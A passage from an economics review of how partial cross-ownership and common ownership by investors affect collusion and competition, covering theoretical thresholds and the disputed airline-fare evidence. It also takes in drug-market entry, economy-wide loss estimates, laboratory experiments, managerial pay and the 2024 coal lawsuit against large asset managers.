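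Whether that deters a firm depends on its discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar it will receive next period. A loss of one dollar in every later period costs δ/(1 − δ) today, so collusion holds if

gain from cheating ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss per later period.

Take price competition with identical products again. Each firm earns 1,800 per period from colluding. A firm that undercuts gains an extra 1,800 by taking the whole 3,600 for one period, but then earns nothing, losing 1,800 in each later period. It will keep colluding if its discount factor δ is at least 1/2. After a quarter exchange, a firm that undercuts keeps only 2,700 of the 3,600. Its gain falls to 900 while its later loss stays at 1,800 per period, so a δ of 1/3 is enough. In general, collusion requires a δ of at least (1 − λ)/2. Gilo and colleagues get the equivalent result for two firms that own 25% of each other.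 In their example, the controllers receive 50 each from collusion and 80 from cheating, and the threshold is 0.375.

So stakes that don't affect price competition in a single round can make collusion much easier over many rounds. They reduce the temptation to cheat, and the punishment stays as harsh as before because the price still falls to cost.

When firms choose quantities, stakes also soften the punishment for cheating. Each colluding firm produces 30 and earns 1,800. Without stakes, a cheater does best by producing 45, which earns it 2,025 before collusion breaks down and each firm earns 1,600. With quarter stakes, the cheater produces only 40. Its own business earns 2,000 and its rival's earns 1,500, so it ends up with 1,875 after the two exchange quarter shares of their profits. But each firm now earns 1,728 under ordinary competition, so the cheater loses less if collusion breaks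 down.

| Form of competition | Gain from cheating | Loss per later period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, no stakes | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.50 |
| Prices, quarter exchange | 900 | 1,800 | 0.33 |
| Quantities, no stakes | 225 | 200 | 0.53 |
| Quantities, quarter exchange | 75 | 72 | 0.51 |

The gain from cheating on quantities falls by two thirds and the later loss by almost as much, so the threshold barely moves. The formula for this case is

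(3 + λ)²/((3 + λ)² + 8(1 + λ)),

which declines from 0.53 at λ = 0 to 0.50 as λ approaches 1. Some caution is needed in reading any of these thresholds. A firm that can change its prices every month and borrows at ordinary interest rates has a monthly discount factor above 0.99, so it would pass all four tests. Lowering the threshold matters only where firms are slow to detect cheating, or expect the market to change before a punishment could bite.

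Malueg (1992), in *Collusive behavior and partial ownership of rivals*, found that stakes can make collusion harder. As de Haas and Paha describe the result, this happens with convex demand, where each increase in output lowers the price by less than the one before. The softer punishment can then outweigh the smaller temptation. Constant-elasticity demand is convex and gives a mild example. If a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by 2% and the cost per unit is constant, the required discount factor falls from 0.53 without stakes to 0.48 at λ = 0.6, then rises to 0.49 at λ = 0.9, so beyond some point larger stakes make collusion harder.

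Gilo and colleagues think the smaller temptation probably dominates in practice, because firms would otherwise have no incentive to invest in rivals. That inference is weak when investors hold stakes for other reasons, as index funds do. De Haas and Paha also cite work on firms that buy shares to save on production costs or to finance a partner that is short of money.

The possibility of a fine strengthens the case that stakes can undermine collusion. De Haas and Paha add a competition authority that detects collusion with some probability and penalises it, and find that stakes may then destabilise collusion even when demand isn't convex, and even when firms compete on price with identical products. The quantity example suggests why. Colluding is worth 200 per period more than competing if the firms have no stakes, but only 72 more after a quarter exchange. An expected fine of 100 per period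 would leave collusion worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. If the firms without stakes were patient enough to collude, their margin would be 60, while the firms with stakes would compete at a margin of 48, so the stakes would lower the price.

Buying a stake may also help to start collusion, by making a firm's restraint more believable. Rodriguez (1991), in *Some Antitrust Concerns of Partial Equity Acquisitions*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that a firm may cut prices only because it fears that its rival is about to. The firm has less to fear if it knows that the rival owns shares that would lose value in a price war.

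Rodriguez argues that this effect becomes insignificant when the firms compete in only a small part of their business, and applies the argument to Kuwait's purchase of 21.6% of British Petroleum. Kuwait's own oil company competed with BP mainly in refining and distribution, and BP's oil marketing division earned $703 million in 1987, about 31% of the group's profit. Losing all of that profit would have cost Kuwait, as a shareholder, only about $152 million a year. British authorities nevertheless ordered Kuwait to cut its holding to 9.9%. The $152 million estimate leaves out what Kuwait could have gained by competing harder. In a small market the gain from a price cut is also small, and each dollar BP lost would still have cost Kuwait 21.6 cents.

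### The firm most tempted to cheat

With more than two firms, the stability of collusion depends on the firm with the strongest incentive to break it, which antitrust economists call the maverick. Gilo and colleagues study price competition among any number of equally efficient firms, and prove that increasing one firm's stake in another never makes collusion harder. It makes collusion easier only if every maverick has a direct or indirect stake in the firm that buys the shares, and the firm whose shares it buys is not a maverick.

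A firm with no stake in any rival is always a maverick, and one such firm is enough to cancel the effect of everyone else's holdings. If three firms compete and two of them own a quarter of each other, collusion requires a discount factor of 2/3, the same as without any stakes, because the third firm is just as tempted to undercut the others. Gilo and colleagues conclude that authorities needn't worry much about a one-sided stake among similar firms.

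Buying shares in the maverick doesn't help either. The buyer receives the same fraction of the maverick's profit whether the maverick colludes or cheats, so the stake doesn't change the maverick's choice. American merger guidelines treat the acquisition of a maverick as a particular danger. That makes sense for a full merger, because the buyer can then set the maverick's prices, which a passive stake doesn't allow.

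More competitors normally make collusion harder, but cross-shareholding can reverse this. If every firm owns 10% of every other, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.66 with four firms to 0.69 with six, then falls to 0.45 with ten. With ten firms, rivals hold 90% of the claims on each firm's profit, and a firm that cheats takes business mostly from companies it partly owns. Equal holdings are the most favourable to collusion. If one firm then sells some of its shares in a rival to another competitor, the seller becomes the maverick, the firm most tempted to cheat, and collusion gets harder even though total cross-shareholding hasn't changed. Gilo and colleagues mention such a deal in the steel industry, where Arcelor of Luxembourg bought shares in the Brazilian steelmaker CST from another Brazilian producer.

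When firms' costs differ, however, a one-sided stake can help sustain collusion. Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev (2013), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion under cost asymmetries*, show that without stakes the most efficient firm has the strongest incentive to break from collusion, because it would still make a profit after collusion collapsed. A stake held by that firm alone can be enough to keep it colluding. It can also raise the collusive price, since less efficient firms prefer higher prices and the efficient firm now shares in their profits. The efficient firm does best to invest in its most efficient rival first.

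In a quantity game, a one-sided stake can have the opposite effect and prevent collusion. In the earlier example, a firm with a claim on a quarter of its rival's profit cut its output so far that the rival earned 1,904 under ordinary competition, more than the 1,800 it would earn from an equal split of the monopoly profit. The rival keeps three quarters of its profit either way, so it would rather compete, however patient it is. De Haas and Paha find more generally that when cross-shareholdings raise profits under competition, a stake in a firm makes that firm harder to keep in a collusive arrangement.

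The firms could respond by dividing the profit unequally. In *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, Pal and Petrakis let two firms bargain over the division and find that larger stakes can still destabilise collusion if the holdings are sufficiently unequal. In their example, firm A has a claim on 10% of firm B's profit, firm B has a claim on 42% of firm A's profit, and firm A has 40% of the bargaining power. If both claims grow by one percentage point, the discount factor required for collusion rises from 0.51342 to 0.51346. Making the claims more unequal while keeping their average the same raises it more, but only to 0.517.

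These changes are far too small to matter for policy by themselves. How the firms divide the collusive profit matters more. If they divide it so that their owners' payoffs stay in the same ratio as under competition, only the average stake affects how stable collusion is, and a higher average always makes it more stable. Pal and Petrakis add that a firm strong enough to demand more than this may do better to ask for less, because a partner with too small a share will cheat.

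### Why caring can weaken a threat

Mutual sympathy can soften punishment in the same way. Bernheim and Stark's *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) challenged the view that altruism always improves how families share resources or makes cooperation more rewarding. It argued, in part, that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal.

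To illustrate this argument with the quantity game, suppose two people each put a weight of one third on the other's profit. If one breaks an agreement to produce 30 each, they go back to producing 36 each, whereas selfish rivals would go back to 40. Neither can credibly threaten to produce more than 36. Producing 40 while the other produces 36 would earn an extra 32 but cost the other 144, and a third of that loss, 48, outweighs the gain. But they also gain less from cheating, enough to make their agreement slightly more stable than one between selfish rivals. With convex demand, a somewhat larger weight on the other's profit could make it less stable.

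Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists are easy to exploit. If only one of the two producers cares about the other, with a weight of one quarter, that producer earns 1,428 and the selfish one 1,904, as with the one-sided stake. A shareholder would recover the 476 difference as income from its stake, but the altruist recovers none of it. According to *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, an altruist who expects to be exploited may do something undesirable now to discourage it, and everyone can end up worse off. For instance, a parent who knows they will always rescue an overspending child might refuse to help early on, when the money would have done the most good.

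## What has been found in markets and in the laboratory?

Most of the evidence from markets is about common ownership, because large American investors must disclose their holdings, which researchers can compare with prices. The clearest evidence about stakes that rivals hold in each other comes from a laboratory experiment.

### How much common ownership is there?

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson estimate that λ, averaged over every pair of companies in the S&P 500, rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most of those pairs, such as an oil company and a software maker, don't compete. Ederer and Tecu therefore read the increase only as a sign that the potential for harm has grown. The estimates also assume that managers follow their owners' interests exactly, which may not be true.

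The data come from institutions that manage more than $100 million, so they leave out founders, other insiders and small investors. Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz (2022) filled part of this gap for 2003 to 2020 by adding the filings of insiders and other large shareholders. As Ederer and Tecu report, 10% to 20% of firms had a dominant insider, activist or other non-financial owner among their largest shareholders. Insiders usually hold few shares in competitors, so leaving them out tends to overstate λ. Activists often own several firms in the same industry, so leaving them out can understate it. Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz also found more common ownership within industries than between them.

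### Airline fares

Airline routes are convenient for testing the theory because each route is a separate market with public data on fares and passenger numbers, and the airlines that serve it change over time. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, asked whether fares rose on a route when its airlines came to have more owners in common. Their study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018 and prompted most of the research that followed.

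They measured common ownership with a modified version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration. The HHI adds up the squares of the firms' market shares and runs from near 0, for many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The modified index is

HHI + 10,000 × Σ λᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the market shares of two different firms, written as fractions, and the sum counts each pair once in each direction. Two airlines with half of a route each have an HHI of 5,000. If each has a λ of one third, common ownership adds 1,667 points.

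Common ownership added about 2,000 points to measured market concentration on the average airline route in 2014. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed harm from a merger that added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

Azar and colleagues then compared the fares that the same airline charged on the same route in different quarters between 2001 and 2014. They removed the effects of changes common to all routes, such as changes in fuel prices, and controlled for the ordinary HHI. Fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a large effect for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which counts against the explanation that investors bought airline shares because they foresaw strong demand. Strong demand should have raised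 both passenger numbers and fares.

Investors might still have chosen their airlines for some other reason connected with fares. Azar and colleagues therefore used a natural experiment, an event that changed ownership for reasons unrelated to air travel. In 2009 BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. Airline shares were a tiny part of either portfolio, so fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. On some routes the two firms had held shares in competing airlines, which the deal brought under one owner. Azar and colleagues calculated how much the index on each route would have risen if the two portfolios had been combined just before the announcement, then compared fares on routes with large and small predicted increases.

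This test implied that common ownership as a whole had raised fares by 10–12%, although the acquisition itself raised them by only about half a percent. The larger figure is an extrapolation from a small change in ownership to one roughly twenty times as big, and it holds only if the effect grows in proportion.

### The dispute over market shares

The modified index depends on market shares, which depend on fares. Suppose two airlines with a λ of one third split a route equally, and one of them cuts its fares until it has 90% of the passengers. The common ownership term falls along with fares, from 1,667 points to 600, even though ownership hasn't changed. Controlling for the ordinary HHI doesn't remove this problem, because fares affect the HHI too.

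Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested which part of the index produced the correlation. They built one version with true market shares and false ownership data, and another with true ownership data and market shares frozen at a single quarter's levels. Fares rose strongly with the first version and showed no significant relationship with the second. They concluded that the original result came from market shares and was probably spurious.

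Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, replied that the frozen market shares still changed when an airline left a route, because Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero without reallocating it to the airlines that stayed. If three equal airlines have a λ of one third and one leaves, the frozen version of the common ownership term falls from 2,222 points to 741, although the remaining two have the same owners as before. The true term would fall only to 1,667. Fares may well rise when a competitor leaves, so this artificial drop could hide a real connection between ownership and fares.

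The reply proposed a measure that averages the change in λ across the airlines present on a route in two successive quarters, then adds up these averages over time. Fares rose with this measure. When Azar and colleagues used it to isolate the part of the index that comes from ownership, the estimated effect was larger than in their original comparison. The new coefficients imply that fares are about 5–7% higher on an average route, where common ownership adds 2,000 points to the index.

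In their reply, Azar and colleagues identify a flaw in the frozen-share test, so the test can't show that ownership has no effect. They don't claim to have established that ownership causes high fares, and the reply doesn't establish this, because investors' choices may still depend on how they expect each airline to perform. Dennis and colleagues have since published a response.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankruptcy. In half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection. The original study assumed that shareholders of a bankrupt airline kept their control and their claims on its profit. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker correlation if shareholders lose either one. Azar and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object that the alternative calculation gives these rights to nobody, when they pass to the airline's creditors. A creditor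 that also owns shares in a rival could have reason to want less competition, but neither side has measured this.

Dennis and colleagues also questioned the data on control. The original study used the voting rights that institutions report to the US securities regulator, but institutions classify these rights inconsistently, and the same institution may change its classification from year to year. The correlation became statistically insignificant when Dennis and colleagues assumed that investors influence managers by talking to them or threatening to sell their shares, instead of by voting.

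### Testing what airlines maximise

A structural model avoids the problem with the index because market shares are a result of the model instead of an input. Researchers first estimate how passengers respond to fares and what it costs to carry them. They then calculate the fares that airlines would charge at different values of λ and see which values fit the data best. The answer depends on whether the assumptions about demand, costs and competition are right.

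Studies of airlines disagree about whether common ownership raises fares. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) found no evidence that it does. Ederer and Tecu report that Park and Seo (2019) found that it does, and that Azar and Ribeiro (2022) did too, though the effect Azar and Ribeiro estimated was much smaller than the ownership formula predicts. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) treated route entry and pricing as separate decisions. In the best-fitting model, airlines followed their owners' interests in full when deciding whether to enter a route, but maximised only their own profit when setting fares.

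The findings of several of these studies could be compatible because they concern different effects. If common owners mostly discourage airlines from entering each other's routes, fares will be higher on routes with more common ownership, even if every airline already flying those routes competes as hard as it can.

### Owners with shares in other industries

As O'Brien objected, the index also leaves out the airlines' suppliers and corporate customers, which the same investors often own. Exxon, Apple and Microsoft, for example, all buy air travel. Early in 2022 Vanguard had $30.1 billion in Exxon and $413 billion in Apple and Microsoft, compared with $7.2 billion in Delta, Southwest and United combined, according to *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023).

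Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, turned this objection into a test. They start from a model of a whole economy in which an industry that expands becomes cheaper relative to the others, which raises the real profits of firms elsewhere. An airline's margin over cost, as a fraction of its price, is then proportional to

s + (1 − s)λ_within − λ_across,

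where s is its market share, λ_within is the average weight it puts on other airlines, and λ_across is the average weight it puts on firms in other industries.

For five equal airlines with no common ownership, the expression is 0.2. With a λ_within of one third, it rises to 0.47. If λ_across is also one third, it drops to 0.13, so airlines compete harder than if they had no owners in common. The margin is zero when the weight on every firm in the economy is 1, which reverses Rotemberg's conclusion that investors who diversify fully could turn the economy into a monopoly. This version of the model assumes that employers compete for workers and so can't use their size to hold down wages.

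Azar and Vives then reanalyzed the airline data using both weights. They also replaced proportional control with the Banzhaf index, which assigns each shareholder control according to how many coalitions of voters would lose their majority without that shareholder, so an owner with 51% has complete control. Their main results were the same under either rule.

Azar and Vives found that fares rose as common ownership within the industry increased and fell as common ownership across industries increased. Together, the two effects predicted higher fares on some routes and lower fares on others. They found the same signs when they used only the changes in ownership that followed mergers between financial institutions.

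Holdings by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were associated with lower fares overall, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher fares. This complicates the earlier natural experiment's finding that BlackRock's expansion through its 2009 acquisition raised fares. The two results are compatible if the acquisition strengthened links among airlines more than those between airlines and other industries. But they suggest that rules aimed at index funds could miss the investors whose holdings matter most.

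### Prices in other industries

Azar, Raina and Schmalz (2021) found that American banks with more common ownership paid depositors lower interest, but Grundl and Gramlich (2024) found no significant correlation between the two. *Recent Studies on Common Ownership, Firm Behavior, and Market Outcomes* (Schmalz, 2021) reviews studies that link common ownership to higher prices for seeds and hundreds of consumer goods, and to greater market power among European beverage makers after the BlackRock acquisition.

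In one of the studies that Schmalz describes, hospital prices rose 12% in regions where common ownership had increased the most, compared with regions where it had increased less. The study used billed prices, which American insurers rarely pay. In other research, the correlation between billed and actual prices was between 0.24 and 0.47, so the 12% may not reflect the prices actually paid.

The evidence from breakfast cereal is less favourable. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) estimated a structural model and, as Ederer and Tecu report, found that cereal prices are better explained by firms maximising their own profit than by firms giving rivals' profits the full weight the ownership formula implies. They couldn't rule out a smaller positive weight, so the finding is evidence against using the formula's λ to predict prices, but it doesn't show that the true λ is zero. It also comes from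 a single industry with a few well-known brands.

Studies that compare many industries have mostly found less evidence that common ownership affects competition. Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2020) found no robust correlation between common ownership and an industry's profitability or prices. Schmalz replies that such studies define industries so broadly that many of the firms they treat as rivals don't compete, which would hide any effect.

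Boller and Scott Morton (2020) instead studied how share prices reacted when a company joined the S&P 500. Index funds then have to buy the company's stock, so it has more owners in common with rivals already in the index. Those rivals' share prices rose by more than the market would explain, and rose most where common ownership increased most, as if investors expected softer competition.

Gerardi and colleagues object that this method compares firms with others from different industries, which may have been growing at different rates. They raise a related objection to studies that use mergers between asset managers. The largest of those mergers happened around the financial crisis of 2008–09, and the affected firms were often in faster-growing industries that recovered well for unrelated reasons. This objection is weaker for the airline test, which compares routes within one industry, though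 routes may also have recovered at different speeds.

Their review concludes that the newest and most careful studies contain little evidence of harm. When they wrote, however, only two published papers had used the methods they recommend, and one of those was about insider trading. The other found that common ownership led to more competition and more investment. Two papers are a small basis for overturning a literature in which, as their own survey shows, most studies had found some effect. The reviewers on both sides have also taken part in the dispute. Schmalz and Tecu co-wrote the original airline study, and Gerardi and Schenone co-wrote the one that criticized it.

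### Keeping a competitor out

A low-priced entrant can cost an established firm far more than the entrant earns. Suppose a generic drug would earn its maker 20 and reduce the brand-name manufacturer's profit by 80. An independent company would launch the drug, but one that put a weight λ above 1/4 on the manufacturer's profit would not, because it would count more than 20 of the manufacturer's loss as its own. Two generic makers that already sell the same drug might compete almost normally at that λ, so a modest weight can affect entry more than price.

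Ederer and Tecu describe a test by Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025), who studied which generic manufacturers entered the market when American drugs sold by a single brand-name company lost regulatory protection. Common ownership between a generic company and the brand significantly reduced entry. This is a sharper test than a comparison of prices because every potential entrant has a clear moment to decide. However, investors chose which companies to hold, and they might have favoured generic makers that were unlikely to enter for some other reason.

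A generic company can also challenge a brand-name company's patent before it expires, and the two sometimes settle. In some settlements, the brand-name company pays the challenger to delay its launch. Xie and Gerakos (2020) found that patent disputes were more likely to end in a settlement when the same institutions owned shares in both companies. In a follow-up study that Schmalz discusses, Xie traced the effect to ownership links between the brand-name company and the first generic company to file a challenge. American law gives that first challenger a period in which no other generic can compete with it, so a settlement that delays its launch can also delay the other generics.

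### The cost to the whole economy

If firms did act on their owners' interests, the total cost could be very large. Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) estimate this cost for all publicly traded American companies in *A Tale of Two Networks*, which appeared in a 2026 issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. They use investors' holdings to calculate λ for each pair of firms and text-based data to measure the similarity of their products. In their model, common ownership softens competition between companies whose products are close substitutes, but has little effect if the products are unrelated. They then compare the outcome under common ownership with one in which every firm maximises only its own profit.

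By this estimate, common ownership in 2021 raised total profits from $2.167 trillion to $3.300 trillion and lowered consumer surplus from $7.402 trillion to $5.003 trillion. Consumers lost about $2.10 for every dollar that firms gained, close to the ratio in the two-firm quantity example. The net loss was 13.2% of total surplus (profits plus consumer surplus), compared with 1.4% in 1995.

These figures depend on who influences managers, so Ederer and Pellegrino repeated the calculation under other assumptions.

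| Assumption about influence | Loss in 2021, % of total surplus |
|---|---|
| Owners have influence in proportion to their shares | 13.2 |
| Large diversified owners have limited attention | 10.2 |
| Only owners with 5% or more have influence | 9.2 |
| Entrenched managers can resist their owners | 3.5 |

Even the lowest estimate assumes that owners' other holdings affect what a firm does. Ederer and Pellegrino estimate how large the loss would be if this were true, so their results aren't evidence that it is. If cereal makers maximise only their own profits, for example, common ownership causes no loss in that market, however much their owners' holdings overlap. The model also assumes that firms choose quantities and that their products are fixed, and it leaves out collusion, effects on wages and any benefits from shared innovation.

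Whether common ownership is harmful may depend on the model. In Azar and Vives's model, margins fall when the weights firms place on each other's profits rise by the same amount within and across industries, so an economy owned by universal investors could be more competitive than one with separate owners.

A loss of 13% should also be visible in broader measures of competition, and economists disagree about whether those have worsened. In one influential estimate, the average ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2018. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, argue that such estimates change considerably with the method used. Margins can also rise because efficient companies cut their costs and win customers from less efficient ones, which is a sign of competition. Their argument doesn't rule out harm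 from common ownership in particular markets, but it makes the rise in margins weak support for an economy-wide estimate.

### Direct stakes in the laboratory

All these studies have to infer how much weight managers put on a rival's profit. An experimenter can instead set that weight by paying participants according to the shares their firms hold in each other. Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) did this in markets where firms sold identical products, competed on price and held equal, non-controlling stakes in each other. Some participants faced the same rivals repeatedly, while others met new ones each time.

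As theory predicts, participants who met repeatedly colluded more when they held stakes in their rivals. But prices among strangers also rose as the stakes grew, even though the Nash equilibrium price stayed at cost.

Benndorf and Odenkirchen explain the result with quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players make mistakes. Each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and expects others to do the same. The more a player would lose by a mistake, the less often they make it. A stake can therefore affect behaviour without changing which option is best, because it changes how much a player loses by choosing the other one.

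This example uses the earlier market with identical products but allows only two prices, 60 and 50 above cost. Together the firms earn 3,600 at the high price and 3,500 at the low one. The table shows how much a firm gains by choosing the low price.

| | Rival chooses high price | Rival chooses low price |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 1,700 | 1,750 |
| Quarter exchange | 825 | 875 |

The low price is better in every case, so the Nash equilibrium is the same with and without stakes. But exchanging quarter stakes cuts the gain from choosing it roughly in half. In the usual form of quantal response equilibrium, the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with the gain, so halving the gain reduces the odds to their square root. If participants without stakes choose the low price 85% of the time, their odds are about 5.7 to 1. After the exchange, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1, and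 they choose it 70% of the time.

When many prices are possible, the effect can build on itself, because a player who expects rivals to price high some of the time risks less by pricing high too. Benndorf and Odenkirchen report that the model explains the strangers' prices well. But the model has an adjustable setting for how sensitive people are to payoffs, so a good fit is weaker support than a correct prediction made in advance.

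The sharp contrast between identical and differentiated products in the one-shot price models therefore depends on firms never passing up a small profit. When people sometimes do, even a modest stake in a rival can soften competition for both kinds of product. A large company with pricing software and a lot of money at risk may make fewer such mistakes than a laboratory participant.

### Direct stakes between companies

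The timing of firms' investments in their rivals can help show whether they use these stakes to soften competition. Leniency laws let the first member of a cartel to confess escape punishment, which makes collusion riskier. Heim and co-authors (2022) found that after countries introduced such laws, firms bought more minority stakes in their competitors. This is what one would expect if firms that could no longer rely on a cartel used shareholdings to limit competition in part. The study measured acquisitions, not prices, so it suggests why firms buy the stakes but can't show whether the stakes soften competition.

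The theory has experimental support for direct stakes, since people who receive part of a rival's income compete less hard against that rival, even when they won't meet again. In the experiment, the participant who set the price also received the income from the stake. Under common ownership, somebody else sets the price and the income goes to investors, who may also own the firm's customers and suppliers. Airline fares have tended to rise with common ownership among airlines, and drug companies have been less likely to enter markets where they share owners with the incumbent, but nobody has established that investors' holdings cause either pattern. Estimates of the weight that firms put on their rivals' profits when setting prices have usually been smaller than the ownership formula implies.

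## Does the decision-maker act on the owners' interests?

A profit weight describes how a firm behaves, but managers, rather than shareholders, set air fares and decide how much coal to mine. A chief executive whose wealth is in her own firm's shares gains nothing when a rival prospers, so her personal λ is zero, whatever weight the ownership formula assigns to her firm. If common ownership softens competition, something must lead managers like her to act on their shareholders' interest in rivals' profits.

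At a hearing in 2018, Noah Phillips, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked researchers "whether a clear mechanism of harm can be identified". Ederer and Tecu describe the main mechanisms that have been proposed. Common owners might vote their shares against competition, press managers directly, put the same people on the boards of rival firms, or approve pay that gives managers less reason to compete.

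### Votes, meetings and shared directors

Shekita (2022) collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened in companies. In one, the activist investor Nelson Peltz fought for influence at the chemical maker DuPont, reportedly to make its revenue grow faster. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which also held shares in DuPont's competitors, voted against him. Their votes fit the theory, but investors who merely doubted Peltz's plan would have voted the same way.

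Large investors also talk to managers. BlackRock reported contacts with more than 2,500 companies in 2023. In some of Shekita's cases, investors urged airlines on earnings calls to cut capacity, which would let rival airlines charge more too. Investors' influence is clearest in venture capital, where funds often sit on the boards of the start-ups they finance. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that funds with stakes in competing start-ups held back the lagging start-up's projects and withheld money from it.

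An investor may not need to ask for softer competition to get it. About 70% of institutional investors receive voting recommendations from one firm, Institutional Shareholder Services. Forsbacka (2024) found that where common ownership was higher, this adviser was more likely to support mergers and shared directors and to oppose pay linked to performance. An adviser whose clients own every competitor could recommend votes that soften competition simply to serve those clients well.

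American law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies. Even so, Nili (2020) found that 16% of companies in the broad S&P 1500 index shared a director with another company in the same narrow industry class in 2016. Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2024) found that a company's prices and margins rose after it began to share a director with a competitor. But shared directors can pass on useful knowledge, as they seem to do among start-ups, and companies may appoint them for their experience rather than because a common owner wants them.

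### Paying managers less to win

Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) proposed a way that common ownership could influence managers without instructions from shareholders. Performance-based pay encourages managers to cut costs. This would benefit every shareholder if prices were fixed, but a firm with lower costs also charges less and takes business from its rivals, so shareholders who own those rivals gain less. They may therefore prefer to give managers high pay that barely depends on results.

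The earlier quantity game shows how this could work. Suppose a bonus would lead the first firm's manager to cut the firm's cost per unit by 12, and each manager chooses the output that is best for their own firm alone.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's profit, before paying the bonus | 1,600 | 2,304 |
| Rival's profit | 1,600 | 1,296 |
| Total output | 80 | 84 |
| Average margin per unit sold | 40 | 42.9 |

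The bonus raises the first firm's profit by 704 and lowers the rival's by 304. If the bonus costs 650, shareholders who own only the first firm will approve it. Shareholders who put a weight of one third on the rival's profit will value the change at about 603 and reject it. Buyers then miss a price cut of 4, even though both managers compete as hard as they can.

Margins are also lower without the bonus, so a researcher looking for unusually high margins would miss the harm. A test like the one on breakfast cereal could correctly find that each firm sets prices to maximize its own profit, because the weight owners put on rivals' profits would affect costs through managers' pay rather than affect the pricing decision.

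Antón and colleagues measured how much chief executives' wealth changes with their firms' performance. Ederer and Tecu report that this sensitivity was 10.5% lower for a firm at the 75th percentile of common ownership than for one at the 25th. The relationship also held when common ownership rose because a firm's competitors joined the S&P 500. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because apart from the rise in common ownership, a competitor joining the index gives a board little reason to change its own executive's pay. Still, a 10.5% difference in incentives might have only a small effect on prices.

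### Why investors might not bother

The legal scholars Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan conclude in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* that most of the proposed mechanisms lack significant empirical support or are implausible. They add that institutional investors gain too little from a rise in the value of their portfolios to take serious legal or reputational risks.

Suppose an asset manager's funds own 7% of every airline and it charges investors 0.1% of their assets each year. If softer competition made the airlines worth $10 billion more, the funds would gain $700 million, but the manager's fees would rise by only $700,000 a year. The fee doesn't change λ, because the manager receives the same fraction of each airline's gain. But λ measures only how much weight an investor would like a firm to give its rivals' profits relative to its own, not how much effort or risk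 the investor would accept to influence the firm.

Tzanaki (2021), in *Varieties and Mechanisms of Common Ownership*, lists Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld among critics who argue that institutions' stakes are small and passive, and so unlikely to do harm or to fall under antitrust law.

Hemphill and Kahan raise a further problem with the evidence. Some strategies, such as organising a cartel, would benefit all of a firm's shareholders, while others, such as giving up sales to a rival, would benefit only those who also own the rival. As Tzanaki explains their argument, studies based on the modified concentration index test for conflict between shareholders who also own the rival and those who don't, so they can't show that common owners help firms collude. Rock and Rubinfeld have considered whether common owners might coordinate cartels.

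The main reply is that influence can be passive. Ederer and Tecu note that index funds' blocks of votes are often large enough to decide a contested question, so a fund can affect the outcome by declining to support a change. Tzanaki likewise argues that passive influence can harm competition in some circumstances. Antón and colleagues' results on pay are evidence for one form of passive influence.

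Hemphill and Kahan accept one mechanism, which they call selective omission. An investor presses for changes that help one firm without hurting the others it owns, and keeps quiet about changes that would help the firm at the others' expense. This takes almost no effort, carries little legal risk and leaves hardly any evidence. It also gives investors only weak control, because managers who want to compete hard can still do so. That may be one reason estimates of λ from prices tend to be lower than the values the ownership formula gives.

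### The coal suit

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their shares in American coal producers. The states alleged that the three asset managers had actively pushed coal companies to produce less, using their votes and meetings with executives, and had agreed with one another to do so.

Their central example is the South Powder River Basin in Wyoming. As Ederer and Tecu summarise the complaint, three publicly traded companies mined about 63% of the basin's coal in 2022, and the asset managers together owned between 30% and 34% of each. The states alleged that companies with these owners cut production while privately held ones didn't, and that prices and profits rose. They also cited the managers' votes against directors whose companies hadn't disclosed enough about climate risk, and the managers' membership of investor groups such as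 Climate Action 100+.

The states argued that a merger of the three coal companies would be presumptively illegal, but they did not calculate a λ. Comparing common ownership to a merger assumes a λ of 1. If the asset managers acted as one owner with 30% of each company, and a different owner held the other 70% of each, proportional control would give a λ of about 0.16. It would approach 1 only if the remaining owners were all very small.

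In a statement of interest filed in May 2025, the two federal antitrust agencies rejected the managers' argument that the exemption for stock bought "solely for investment" automatically protects passive minority investors. An investor who buys shares only as an investment can still break the law by later using them to reduce competition. But the agencies defended index investing and ordinary involvement in corporate governance, and took no position on whether merely owning shares in competing companies could be illegal.

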